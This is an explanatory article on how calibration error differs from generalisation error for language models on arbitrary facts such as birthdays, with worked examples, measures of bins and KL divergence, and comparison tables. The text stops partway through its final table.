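# Calibration error in generative models on arbitrary facts, and how it differs from generalisation error

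## What is an arbitrary fact, and what does it mean for a model to give it a probability?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. Developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts a large body of existing text well, and it can then produce new text. Some of that text is fluent, plausible and false, which most people in the field call hallucination. Calibration error and generalisation error both measure how good the model's probabilities are. Generalisation error is how badly the model does on text that wasn't used in its training. Calibration error is a narrower measure of whether statements to which the model gives a certain probability turn up, on average, that often in real text.

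Calibration error and generalisation error can differ greatly, most clearly on facts that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. Much of the theory goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, in which Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, a model with little calibration error must generate false statements at a rate one can estimate by counting facts in the training data. Their argument depends on a particular view of what a language model is and on a distinction between two kinds of fact.

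### From texts to statements

Here, a language model is a probability distribution over texts, which means it assigns a probability to every possible text and these probabilities add up to one. The model computes a text's probability by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) For example, if the three words of a text have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, each given the words before it, the text has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01.

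The same distribution serves for prediction and for generation, but one that accurately describes what people write can still generate false statements. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard that offers "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" works well, because people do write such sentences. If the keyboard's model composes such a sentence from scratch, however, it makes up the details, and the result is nearly always false.

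*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that generating text word by word does not explain why models produce false statements, even though a model that has already produced "Adam Kalai was born on" has to finish with some date. Any distribution over whole texts has an equivalent word-by-word form, and human speakers also produce one word at a time. However, this equivalence ignores how much computation is needed. People rarely compose a book in a single pass from start to finish, even though they can type out the finished text that way.

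The same fact can be worded in different ways, so the theory adds up the probabilities of all the texts that express it. Suppose "Ana was born on 4 March" has probability 0.006, "Ana's birthday is 4 March" has probability 0.004, and no other wording occurs. The statement then has probability 0.01. Kalai and Vempala work with facts rather than words because good calibration on words shows little about facts. Trigram models, an old kind that predicts each word from the two before it, are naturally well calibrated on words but mostly produce gibberish. To keep the sums simple, Kalai and Vempala also assume that each text contains at most one statement.

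The data distribution, p, is how often each statement occurs in the text that developers draw their training data from. The model distribution, g, is how often the trained model generates each statement.

### Arbitrary facts, systematic facts and claims that nobody can check

An arbitrary fact is a true statement that nobody can infer from other facts, such as what a particular person ate, where and on which day. A systematic fact, such as 572 being less than 120,523, follows from a rule, so a model that has learned the rule can infer the fact without having seen that pair of numbers in training. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as another arbitrary fact, since no rule makes it 1977 and not 1978. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers an analogy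 from image recognition. Given millions of labelled photographs, an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the labels were the animals' birthdays, no algorithm would do well on a new photograph, however advanced it was.

Whether a fact is arbitrary depends on the rest of the training data, not on the fact's subject. Kalai and Vempala's lunch example excludes anyone who eats the same thing in the same place every day, because that person's next lunch can be predicted from the previous ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that scientific discoveries are neither clearly arbitrary nor clearly predictable, because existing knowledge can make one new hypothesis more plausible than another without settling either.

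Models get both arbitrary and systematic facts wrong, and the mistakes can look alike. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They also asked it how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. The counting mistake is a defect of that model, since DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Spelling things out cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training data. Kalai and Vempala's theory covers only errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and they state that there is no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

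A claim that nobody can check is still true or false. A stranger's unlisted birthday, for example, is a definite date, but we lack evidence of which date it is. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) count unlisted birthdays among the questions that will stay unanswerable even for models that can search the web.

The difference matters when grading real output. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. They then split a sample of the articles into single claims and used another model to compare each claim with outside evidence. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% open. The model's error rate on these subjects could therefore be anywhere from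 1.2%, if all the open claims are true, to nearly 32%, if all of them are false, and the evidence used cannot narrow that range.

Better evidence can sometimes settle an open claim. Saeed and Razniewski describe a case in a second paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026). Of ten claims in an article about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a scholarly society, Wikipedia supported four and left six open. A search of selected websites then supported five of those six. An open claim is therefore not necessarily false, and is often a true claim about an obscure subject.

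The theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that every statement is either true or false. Kalai and Vempala suggest leaving out borderline cases, such as a citation that differs from the real one only in an author's middle name.

### A hundred birthdays

Birthdays are a convenient example because one can list every possible statement. For 100 people, ignoring 29 February, there are 100 × 365 = 36,500 possible statements of the form "this person was born on this date". Each person has one birthday, so 100 of the statements are true and 36,400 are false, or 364 false statements for every true one.

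Suppose that real text mentions all 100 people equally often and always gets their birthdays right, and that the birthdays fall on random days, so one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. Then p gives each true statement a probability of 0.01 and each false statement a probability of zero. Real text mentions some people more than others and contains errors. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text to show that models make errors even then, and they expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods.

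The training data give the birthdays of 60 of the people, so 60 statements are seen, all of them true, and 36,440 are unseen. Each person has only one birthday, so Ana's known birthday rules out the other 364 dates for her, and the 60 known birthdays together rule out 60 × 364 = 21,840 of the unseen statements. The remaining 14,600 concern the 40 people whom the training data never mention. Forty of these statements are true, but nothing in the training data indicates which.

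An unseen statement can therefore be true. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a paper about models with limited memory, however, adopts a "closed-world assumption" under which every unseen statement counts as false. For the question here, the whole difficulty comes from the unseen truths. Each of the 40 has probability 0.01 in p, so 40 × 0.01 = 0.40 of all fresh text concerns a birthday that was not in the training data. Statisticians call this share the missing mass.

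### Measuring the distance between g and p

A blank model is one that has learned nothing and gives all 36,500 statements the same probability, 1/36,500. There are several ways to measure how bad it is.

The generation error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, which is the sum of g over all false statements. For the blank model, this is 36,400 × 1/36,500 = 0.997, so the model almost never generates a true birthday.

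Log loss measures prediction. For each statement y that turns up in fresh text, take the probability g(y) that the model gave it and compute −ln g(y), where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is small when the model gave the statement a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The log loss is the average over fresh text:

log loss = Σ p(y) × (−ln g(y))

The blank model's log loss is ln 36,500 = 10.51. Even a perfect model, with g equal to p, has a log loss of ln 100 = 4.61, because no model can predict which of the 100 people the next text will mention.

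The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from p to g is the part of the log loss above that floor:

KL(p‖g) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/g(y))

For the blank model, the KL divergence is ln(0.01 × 36,500) = ln 365 = 5.90, which is 10.51 minus 4.61. We call this quantity "prediction error" and use it as the usual measure of generalisation error. The floor depends only on p, so any change to the model that lowers the log loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. This is why Kalai and Vempala can describe the first stage of training, in which developers fit the model to a large collection of text, as an attempt to minimise KL divergence. However, developers have only a sample from p, and a model can fit the sample closely and still do badly on fresh text. In the birthday example, the sample contains nothing about 40 of the people.

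Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that p and g give to any one group of statements:

TV(p, g) = ½ Σ |p(y) − g(y)|

The distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no statement in common. For the blank model, the distributions differ most on the group of true statements, to which p gives probability 1 and g gives 1/365, so the distance is 1 − 1/365 ≈ 0.997.

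That figure equals the generation error rate. Since p gives false statements zero probability, the gap between g and p on the group of false statements is exactly the generation error rate. Total variation distance is the largest gap on any group, so the generation error rate can never exceed it. A model close to p by this measure therefore seldom generates falsehoods.

The converse is false, because a model can make no generation errors and still be a very poor predictor. For example, a model that only ever generates Ana's correct birthday has a generation error rate of zero. But its total variation distance from p is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, nearly the maximum, and its log loss is infinite because it gives probability zero to 99 statements that occur in real text.

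### The weather forecaster

The idea of calibration predates language models and comes from the study of forecasts. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) contains the standard illustration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain, about 40% of the days they gave a 40% chance, and so on.

This test compares a forecast with a frequency across a group of days, so it does not require any single day to have a "true" probability of rain, a notion Dawid thought doubtful. Calibration can therefore also be applied to statements about birthdays, since a group of them can be, say, one-third true even though each statement is either true or false. Kalai and colleagues point out that there are weaker tests, which require only that the forecaster's average prediction match the share of wet days, either overall or on days when the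 forecast exceeds a chosen threshold. Dawid's test is stricter because it applies at every level of the forecast.

Calibration is a strict test, but a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about tomorrow. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster says "30%" every day. All the days fall into one group, and 30% of them are wet, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The forecast is still close to useless, because it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Dawid gives this example to show that good calibration does not make forecasts good.

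One forecaster repeats the yearly average every day. A colleague says "10%" on half of the days and "50%" on the other half, and each figure matches how often the event happens on those days. A third forecaster says only "0%" or "100%" and is never wrong. All three are perfectly calibrated, so ranking them requires another measure, such as log loss, which is 0.61 for the first forecaster, 0.51 for the colleague and zero for the third.

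For a language model, the test groups statements that have the same probability under g, instead of days that have the same forecast. The blank model gives all 36,500 birthday statements a probability of 1/36,500, so they form a single group. Statements in that group appear in real text with an average frequency of 1/36,500, so the blank model is perfectly calibrated, even though 364 out of every 365 statements it generates are false.

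## How is calibration error defined for a model that generates statements?

The blank model's statements form a single group, but most models give different statements different probabilities, which creates many groups. Calibration error then has to combine the comparisons between each group and real text into one number. Kalai and Vempala define it for any two distributions, p and g, over the same finite list of statements.

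### Averaging p within level sets

Start by sorting the statements into level sets. A level set is the group of all statements to which g gives the same probability. Then average p within each level set: add up the probabilities that the group's statements have in real text, and divide the total equally among them. If B is a level set, p(B) its total probability under p, and |B| the number of statements in it, then every statement y in B receives

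p̄(y) = p(B) / |B|

Kalai and Vempala call p̄ a coarsening of p. It keeps the total of each group and throws away all differences inside the group. The calibration error is the total variation distance between this averaged distribution and g:

calibration error = TV(p̄, g) = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

The notation for this error is Mis_∞(g, p), where "Mis" stands for miscalibration and the infinity sign means that the number of groups has no limit. The error is zero exactly when g equals p̄. The model then passes Dawid's test applied to statements, because for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in real text.

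The formula has a simpler form. Inside a level set B, g is the same for every statement, so it must be g(B)/|B|, and p̄ is p(B)/|B|. Each statement therefore contributes |p(B) − g(B)|/|B| to the sum. There are |B| such statements, so the whole group contributes |p(B) − g(B)|, and

calibration error = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|, summed over the level sets B.

The calibration error is the share of the model's output that would have to move between level sets for each set's total to match its total in real text. It does not depend on how the output is spread within a level set.

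Suppose there are only four statements, the last of which is false, and they occur in real text with probabilities p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0). A model generates them with probabilities g = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so it has two level sets. The first two statements have an average probability of 0.4 in real text, and the model gives each of them 0.4. The last two have an average of 0.1, and the model gives each of them 0.1. The calibration error is therefore zero, but the model is far from p, because the total variation distance between g and p is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4.

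A model is calibrated if and only if it is some coarsening of p, so this p has 14 calibrated models. There are 15 ways to divide four statements into groups, but two of them give the same averages. One of the models is p itself, and another is the blank model, which gives every statement a probability of 0.25. Some are odd. For example, grouping the first statement with the fourth and leaving the other two alone gives (0.35, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35), a calibrated model that generates the false statement as often as the most common true one.

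### A small change and a large jump

Now change the model very slightly, to g′ = (0.41, 0.39, 0.1, 0.1). The first two statements no longer have the same probability, so each is a level set of its own, and nothing averages 0.7 with 0.1 any more. The calibration error becomes

½ × (|0.7 − 0.41| + |0.1 − 0.39| + |0.2 − 0.2|) = 0.29

The calibration error was zero before two of the probabilities changed by 0.01. Yet the change slightly improves the model by other measures, as the total variation distance from p falls from 0.40 to 0.39 and the prediction error falls from 0.392 to 0.377.

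The older measures of calibration have the same defect. In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022) describe a forecaster who faces two equally common cases, one where the event never happens and one where it always does. A forecast of ½ for both is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster slightly lowers the first forecast and raises the second, the standard calibration error jumps from 0 to almost ½, even though both forecasts are now more accurate.

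The jump matters for language models because a real model computes probabilities to many decimal places, so two statements will hardly ever have exactly the same one. Almost every level set then contains a single statement, averaging has no effect, and the calibration error becomes the total variation distance between g and p. Applied literally to a real model, this definition makes calibration as strict a requirement as matching p, although it was meant to be weaker. Błasiok and colleagues make the same complaint about neural networks that classify images or patients, whose outputs also tend to be different for every case.

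They suggest a better measure, the distance from a predictor to the nearest perfectly calibrated one. Applied to statements, this measure gives a sensible answer here. The model g′ is at most 0.01 from the calibrated model g.

### Putting similar probabilities together

The usual remedy is to group statements with similar probabilities, not just equal ones, into bins. One then averages p within each bin and takes the distance to g as before. Averaging p in this way always gives a calibrated model, so the binned distance can overstate, but never understate, the distance from g to the nearest calibrated model.

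Kalai and Vempala define the bins in two ways. Their main version, Mis_b, uses b adaptive bins. It orders the statements from least to most probable under g and divides them so that each bin holds roughly 1/b of the model's output (about a tenth when b = 10). Statements with the same probability under g form a level set and always share a bin, so some bins can be fuller than others or empty.

The other version uses logarithmic bins, each with a width that is a fixed proportion of its upper edge. For a chosen ε between 0 and 1, the bin edges are 1, (1 − ε), (1 − ε)², and so on, with a separate bin for statements of probability zero. With ε = 0.1, the first four edges are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Proportional widths suit statements because their probabilities are very small and vary widely in scale. Ten bins of equal width would put all 36,500 birthday statements into the lowest bin even for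 a perfect model, since the true ones have probability 0.01 and the false ones zero.

The logarithmic bins remove the jump in the four-statement example. One bin runs from 0.387 to 0.430, so it contains 0.41 and 0.39 as well as 0.40. The first two statements share a bin again, and their averaged probability is 0.4. The distance from g′ is ½ × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01.

Kalai and Vempala also define a version that needs only the bins' totals, the generative calibration error:

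GCE_ε(g, p) = ½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)|, summed over the logarithmic bins B.

For level sets, the distance and the half-sum of totals are the same number, as shown above. For bins they can differ, because g is no longer constant inside a group. If the model gives one statement slightly too much and its neighbour slightly too little, the two errors cancel in the bin's total but not in the distance. For g′, the generative calibration error is exactly zero while the distance is 0.01. Kalai and Vempala prove that the cancellation is limited:

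distance − ε ≤ GCE_ε ≤ distance

The right-hand inequality holds because cancelling can only make the sum smaller. The left-hand one holds because every statement in a logarithmic bin has at least (1 − ε) times the bin's average probability under g. Smoothing g within its bins therefore moves at most a share ε of the total probability, and cancelling can remove no more than that.

The table gives the results for the two models above and for the blank model.

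| Measure | g = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | g′ = (0.41, 0.39, 0.1, 0.1) | Blank model (0.25 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance from p | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Level sets, Mis_∞ | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Ten adaptive bins, Mis_10 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Two adaptive bins, Mis_2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0 |
| One bin, Mis_1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Logarithmic bins (ε = 0.1), distance | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Logarithmic bins (ε = 0.1), GCE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

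Adaptive bins do worse than logarithmic ones here. Ten adaptive bins are enough to separate all the level sets, so the jump remains. Two are too few, and the definition, read literally, puts all of g's statements in the same bin, which gives a perfectly calibrated model an error of 0.30.

With a single bin, the measure does not depend on real text. All the statements are in one group, so averaging p over the group gives every statement the same probability, whatever p was. The error is then the distance between g and the uniform distribution. The blank model scores zero, and a model that reproduces p perfectly scores 0.45 in the four-statement example and about 0.997 in the birthday example. A model with Mis_b equal to zero is calibrated, but a calibrated model can have a large Mis_b if the bins are few. Kalai and Vempala point out the single-bin behaviour, but they also write that Mis_b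 is zero exactly when the model is calibrated, however many bins one uses, which is true in only one direction. The generative calibration error has the opposite problem. With one bin it compares 1 with 1, so it is zero for every model.

The binned error can also jump when a small change in probability moves a statement across a bin edge. The logarithmic bins with ε = 0.1 have an edge at 0.387. The model (0.385, 0.385, 0.115, 0.115) has an error of 0.03, but (0.39, 0.38, 0.115, 0.115), whose first two statements lie on either side of the edge, has an error of 0.31. Błasiok and colleagues find the same problem with their two-case forecaster, whose binned error is 0 for an odd number of equal bins and about ½ for an even number. When bins are necessary, they recommend shifting all the edges together by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the result.

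How much the choice of bins matters depends on how the probabilities are distributed. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by having it report its confidence from 0 to 100. Most of the reports were one of a few values, such as 90, 95 and 100, and the measured error differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 bins and 20. By contrast, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, applied Kalai and Vempala's measure to small models and could not distinguish the results for logarithmic bins (ε = 0.1) from those for adaptive bins. A calibration error of 0.29 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the bins, though the choice may make little difference when the probabilities are well spread.

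### A single threshold

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues replace all these groups with one comparison. Let |E| be the number of false statements, which is 36,400 in the birthday example, and let A be the set of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Their measure is

δ = |g(A) − p(A)|

Calibration error is the difference between how often the model generates a statement from A and how often real text contains one. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability each false statement would have if a model generated only false statements, all equally often.

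The blank model gives every birthday statement a probability of 1/36,500, just under the threshold of 1/36,400, so A is empty and δ is zero. A model that has memorised the 60 birthdays in the training data instead generates each with probability 1/60, so A consists of those 60 statements. The model generates nothing else, so g(A) = 1, but only 60% of fresh text concerns these people, so p(A) = 0.6 and δ = 0.4. The level sets give the same figure: ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4.

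δ can be smaller than the level-set error but never larger. Statements with the same probability under g are either all above the threshold or all below it, so A is made up of whole level sets. Averaging p within level sets leaves the total of each set unchanged, which means that p(A) = p̄(A). So δ is the gap between g and p̄ on one particular group of statements. The level-set error is the total variation distance between g and p̄, which is the largest gap on any group, and so δ cannot exceed it.

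δ can be much smaller than the level-set error. The four-statement example shows this with a threshold of 0.2 (the official threshold would be 1 because only one statement is false, which makes it unusable here). For g′, A then contains the first two statements. They appear 80% of the time in both the model's output and real text, so δ is zero, although the level-set error is 0.29. The model divides the 80% wrongly between the two statements, which a single threshold cannot detect.

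The advantage of δ is that an outsider can estimate it without checking whether any text is true. An auditor collects a sample of real texts and a sample of texts generated by the model, has the model compute its probability for each text, and counts the texts in each sample whose probability exceeds the threshold. If the counts are 620 of 1,000 real texts and 900 of 1,000 generated texts, δ is about 0.28, with a standard error of roughly 0.02.

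The auditor must know the threshold, however, and so must have some idea of how many false statements there are. That is easy for birthdays in a fixed format and much harder for open-ended text. The real texts should also be newly sampled. Kalai and colleagues describe them as training samples, but a model that has memorised its training data would then pass when it should fail. The model that memorised 60 birthdays gives a probability above the threshold to every training text and every text it generates, so the auditor would compare 100% with 100% and conclude that δ is zero instead of 0.4.

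Kalai and colleagues prefer δ because their proof needs nothing stronger, and because ordinary training tends to make it small.

### How often a statement occurs and how likely it is to be true

The distribution p measures how often a statement appears in real text, not how likely it is to be true. Albert Einstein's birthday appears many times, whereas a private person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Both dates are true, but p assigns Einstein's a far higher probability, so a model that matches p will generate it far more often.

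Miao and Kearns use Kalai and Vempala's formula, which compares g with p, but they explain calibration in the everyday sense, where a probability is a degree of confidence that something is true. They say that among the statements a model rates near some probability q, a proportion q should be factual. The formula and the explanation give different results even for a perfect model. In the birthday example, a model with g = p gives each of the 100 true statements a probability of 0.01. Its calibration error is zero by the formula, but it is badly miscalibrated by the explanation, because all of the statements it rates at 0.01 are true, not one in a hundred.

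*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026), a later paper on the same theory, states that the framework has no semantic notion of truth. If the training data are drawn from Wikipedia, a fact is whatever occurs in Wikipedia, and the model hallucinates if and only if it generates something that does not occur there. Kalai and Vempala connect frequency to truth by assuming that real text contains no errors. They need this assumption for their theorem about false statements, but not for the definition of calibration error. If a tenth of real text repeated some myth, a perfectly calibrated model with enough level sets to single the myth out would repeat it a tenth of the time.

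The measure compares two frequencies, so nobody has to label any statement true or false. It applies even to statements that nobody can check, such as unlisted birthdays. For the same reason, a low calibration error is no evidence that any particular statement is true.

Research on how well models answer questions mostly uses a different measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), which does need labels. In the form given by *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), each case has a predicted probability Z and a label Y, which is 1 or 0, and

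ECE = average of |(share of cases with Y = 1 among those predicted at Z) − Z|

For answers, Y is 1 if the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and another 50 with 60% confidence and gets 30 right. The model is 10 percentage points too confident on the first group and exactly right on the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05. The ECE can't be computed unless someone marks the answers. In practice researchers put similar confidences into bins here too, and *Noisy-Label Calibration* warns that opposite errors within a bin can then cancel, as they do in the generative calibration error.

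Confidence can be measured from repeated samples instead of reported by the model. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put each question to a model 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning. If 35 of the 50 replies to a question about the capital of France mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 0.7. In their sense, a calibrated model's most common answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence in that answer is 0.7. Like Kalai and Vempala, they take their probabilities from what the model generates, but they compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct.

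The two kinds of calibration are the same in one special case. If we consider only replies to a given question, and every reply in real text is the same correct answer, then that answer has a frequency of 1 and every other answer has a frequency of 0, which matches the truth labels. Outside that case, a result about one kind of calibration doesn't carry over to the other.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating a model's generation frequencies as its confidence, and names Kalai and Vempala among those who do so. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that Ana was born on 4 March and 30% likely that she was born on 5 March. A model that generates each date with the probability that it is true will be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, while a model that always says 4 March will be right 70% of the time. So if the aim is to give correct answers, a model should not generate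 answers in proportion to its confidence in them, and there is no reason to want its generation frequencies to be calibrated.

This objection is sound as advice about answering questions. It is a weaker objection to Kalai and Vempala's theory, which does not recommend calibration as a way to give correct answers and argues that it leads to false ones. But it does show that we should not interpret g as the model's confidence that a statement is true. Kalai and Vempala encourage that interpretation when they say that a calibrated predictor's probabilities are accurate confidences, but the probabilities are accurate as predictions of what the next text will contain.

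### Why calibration on single words is not enough

Calibration can also be tested on the model's predictions of single words. Among all the places where the model gives the next word a probability of 0.7, for example, that word should follow 70% of the time. Trigram models pass this test almost automatically but still get facts wrong. They pass because their probability for a word is just how often it followed the previous two words in the training data.

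Suppose real text consists of two sentences: "Ana was born in March" 70% of the time and "Ben was born in May" 30% of the time. A trigram model begins with "Ana" 70% of the time and with "Ben" 30% of the time, which is correct. When it reaches the month it can see only the words "born in", and after those words "March" follows 70% of the time and "May" 30%. So these are the probabilities it gives, and every one of its word predictions is perfectly calibrated. The month it generates, however, has nothing to do with the name:

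| Statement | Real text, p | Trigram model, g |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, March | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Ana, May | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben, March | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben, May | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The first statement forms one level set, the middle two form another, and the last forms a third. The calibration error for statements is ½ × (0.21 + 0.42 + 0.21) = 0.42, although the error for words is zero. Kalai and colleagues use a similar pair of sentences, about a woman out of her mind and a man out of his, to show that a trigram model must choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time when the two sentences are equally common.

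A further problem, which Nakkiran and colleagues point out, is that a model may word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of the first word depends largely on which phrasing the model is about to use, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the model favours Paris over Rome. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter, so calibration on that letter is calibration on the answer. Good calibration on a multiple-choice exam therefore does not necessarily imply good calibration on text that the model composes freely.

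### Why the statement-level measure is hard to compute

Kalai and Vempala's measure adds up the probabilities of all the wordings of a fact. They consider this an advantage, but acknowledge that it may make the measure intractable to compute. A model can quickly compute the probability of any one text, but the number of possible wordings grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can list them all.

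The alternative is to let the model generate many texts and count how often each statement appears. This works for common statements, but rare ones require far more texts. Statements of arbitrary facts about private people typically have probabilities as small as 1/36,500. Estimating such a probability with a relative standard error of 10% requires seeing the statement about 100 times, which takes about 3.65 million texts. A reader, usually another model, must also decide which statement each text makes.

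p is also unknown, since researchers have only a sample of real text. This is less of an obstacle than it appears, at least for GCE and δ. Both use only the total probability of a group of statements, and one can estimate a total from the fraction of fresh texts that fall into the group without knowing the probability of any single statement. Kalai and colleagues simplify matters further in their 2025 paper by working with texts as they stand and assuming that each fact has only one wording. This makes the probabilities easy to compute, but in ordinary prose it treats two ways of stating the same birthday as two separate items.

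Kalai and Vempala therefore expected experiments to be easier in artificial settings where each fact has one standard form. Miao and Kearns built such a setting from a film database. Each of their texts is a record of six items separated by commas: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. A record can be written in only one way, so the probability of the text is the probability of the statement. They also chose how often each record should occur, so they knew p exactly and could compute the calibration error from its definition. For cases where p is unknown, they derived a substitute based on KL divergence that needs only the training data and the model.

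## Why can a model with no calibration error still be wrong much of the time?

A model has no calibration error when g equals p̄, the average of p within each level set of g. In the birthday example, there are 14,600 possible statements about the birthdays of the 40 people missing from the training data, and only 40 are correct. A model that gives all 14,600 statements the same probability can get the average exactly right, even though nearly everything it generates about these people is false.

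How wrong that makes the model depends on the measure, and researchers use "generalisation error" for several different ones.

### Four meanings of generalisation error

One meaning is the loss on fresh data. For the blank model, the log loss on fresh text is 10.51.

The generalisation gap is the loss on fresh data minus the loss on the training data. The blank model's gap is zero, because it gives a birthday the same probability whether or not the training data contained it. A small gap therefore doesn't mean that a model is good, since the model may do equally badly on training data and fresh data.

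A third meaning is prediction error, KL(p‖g), which is 5.90 nats for the blank model. (Nats are the unit when the logarithms are natural ones.)

The last quantity, the generation error rate, is 99.7% for the blank model. It depends on how much probability the model gives to false statements, while the other three depend on how much it gives to statements that real text contains.

A result about one of these quantities may not hold for another. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about the generation error rate. Developers train models to lower log loss, so arguments about what training achieves are usually about log loss or prediction error. Warnings that a model has only memorised its training data are about the generalisation gap.

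### Splitting the prediction error in two

Prediction error has an exact connection with calibration. Inserting p̄ into the formula for KL divergence gives

KL(p‖g) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y)/p̄(y)) + Σ p(y) × ln(p̄(y)/g(y))

The left-hand sum is KL(p‖p̄). In the right-hand sum, p̄ and g are both constant within a level set, so the logarithm is constant there too. Only the level set's total probability matters, and this total is the same under p̄ as under p. We can therefore replace the p(y) in front of the logarithm with p̄(y), which turns the right-hand sum into KL(p̄‖g). So

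KL(p‖g) = KL(p‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖g)

prediction error = grouping loss + calibration loss

The names come from work on classifiers, models that sort cases into categories. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of the group has cancer, but it could be that everyone in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do. Each person's risk would then be either 100% or 20%, so the model's 60% would be wrong for every person in the group. Grouping loss measures the error that comes from giving the same probability to cases whose true probabilities differ.

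Calibration loss, like calibration error, is zero exactly when g equals p̄. A calibrated model's prediction error is therefore all grouping loss, and the definition of calibration doesn't limit how large that loss can be.

Calibration error, however, is a distance between 0 and 1, whereas calibration loss is in nats and can be infinite. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) similarly notes that for yes-or-no forecasts, the usual calibration error, which averages absolute gaps, is not the calibration term in this kind of split.

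The split also explains the jump in calibration error in the four-statement example, where p = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0). The model g = (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) has a prediction error of 0.392, all of it grouping loss. The model g′ = (0.41, 0.39, 0.1, 0.1) has a prediction error of 0.377, made up of 0.139 in grouping loss and 0.238 in calibration loss, because the error from confusing the first two statements now counts as miscalibration.

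Binning statements has the opposite effect, because it merges level sets, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove can only increase the grouping loss. Binning also makes the split inexact, because g varies within each bin. For the logarithmic bins with ε = 0.1, though, the discrepancy is at most −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats.

### A good predictor must be calibrated

The reverse implication does hold: a model that is close to p must have a small calibration error. Within a level set B, the gap |p(B) − g(B)| comes from adding up the differences p(y) − g(y), and positive and negative differences can cancel. Adding up their absolute values instead can't give a smaller result, so

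½ Σ |p(B) − g(B)| ≤ ½ Σ |p(y) − g(y)|

where the left-hand sum runs over level sets and the right-hand one over statements. The left side is the calibration error and the right side is the total variation distance from p to g. Calibration error can therefore never exceed total variation distance.

Pinsker's inequality extends this to prediction error. The total variation distance between two distributions is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. For example, a model with a prediction error of 0.02 nats has a calibration error of at most √0.01 = 0.1.

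So low prediction error guarantees low calibration error, but low calibration error guarantees very little about prediction.

### Four models of a hundred birthdays

Consider four models of the same 100 people, 60 of whom appear in the training data. Two of the models are the blank model and a perfect model with g = p.

The third, which we can call the spreading model, gives each of the 60 known birthdays a probability of 0.01. It divides the remaining 0.4 equally among the 14,600 possible birthdays of the other 40 people, so each of these gets 0.4/14,600 = 1/36,500. (In practice, one can estimate the 0.4 by counting the facts that appear only once in the training data.)

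The fourth, the memoriser, generates only the 60 known birthdays, each with probability 1/60.

| Model | Calibration error | Prediction error (nats) | Grouping loss | Calibration loss | Gap between fresh and training log loss | Generation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank model | 0 | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Spreading model | 0 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 0 | 2.36 | 39.9% |
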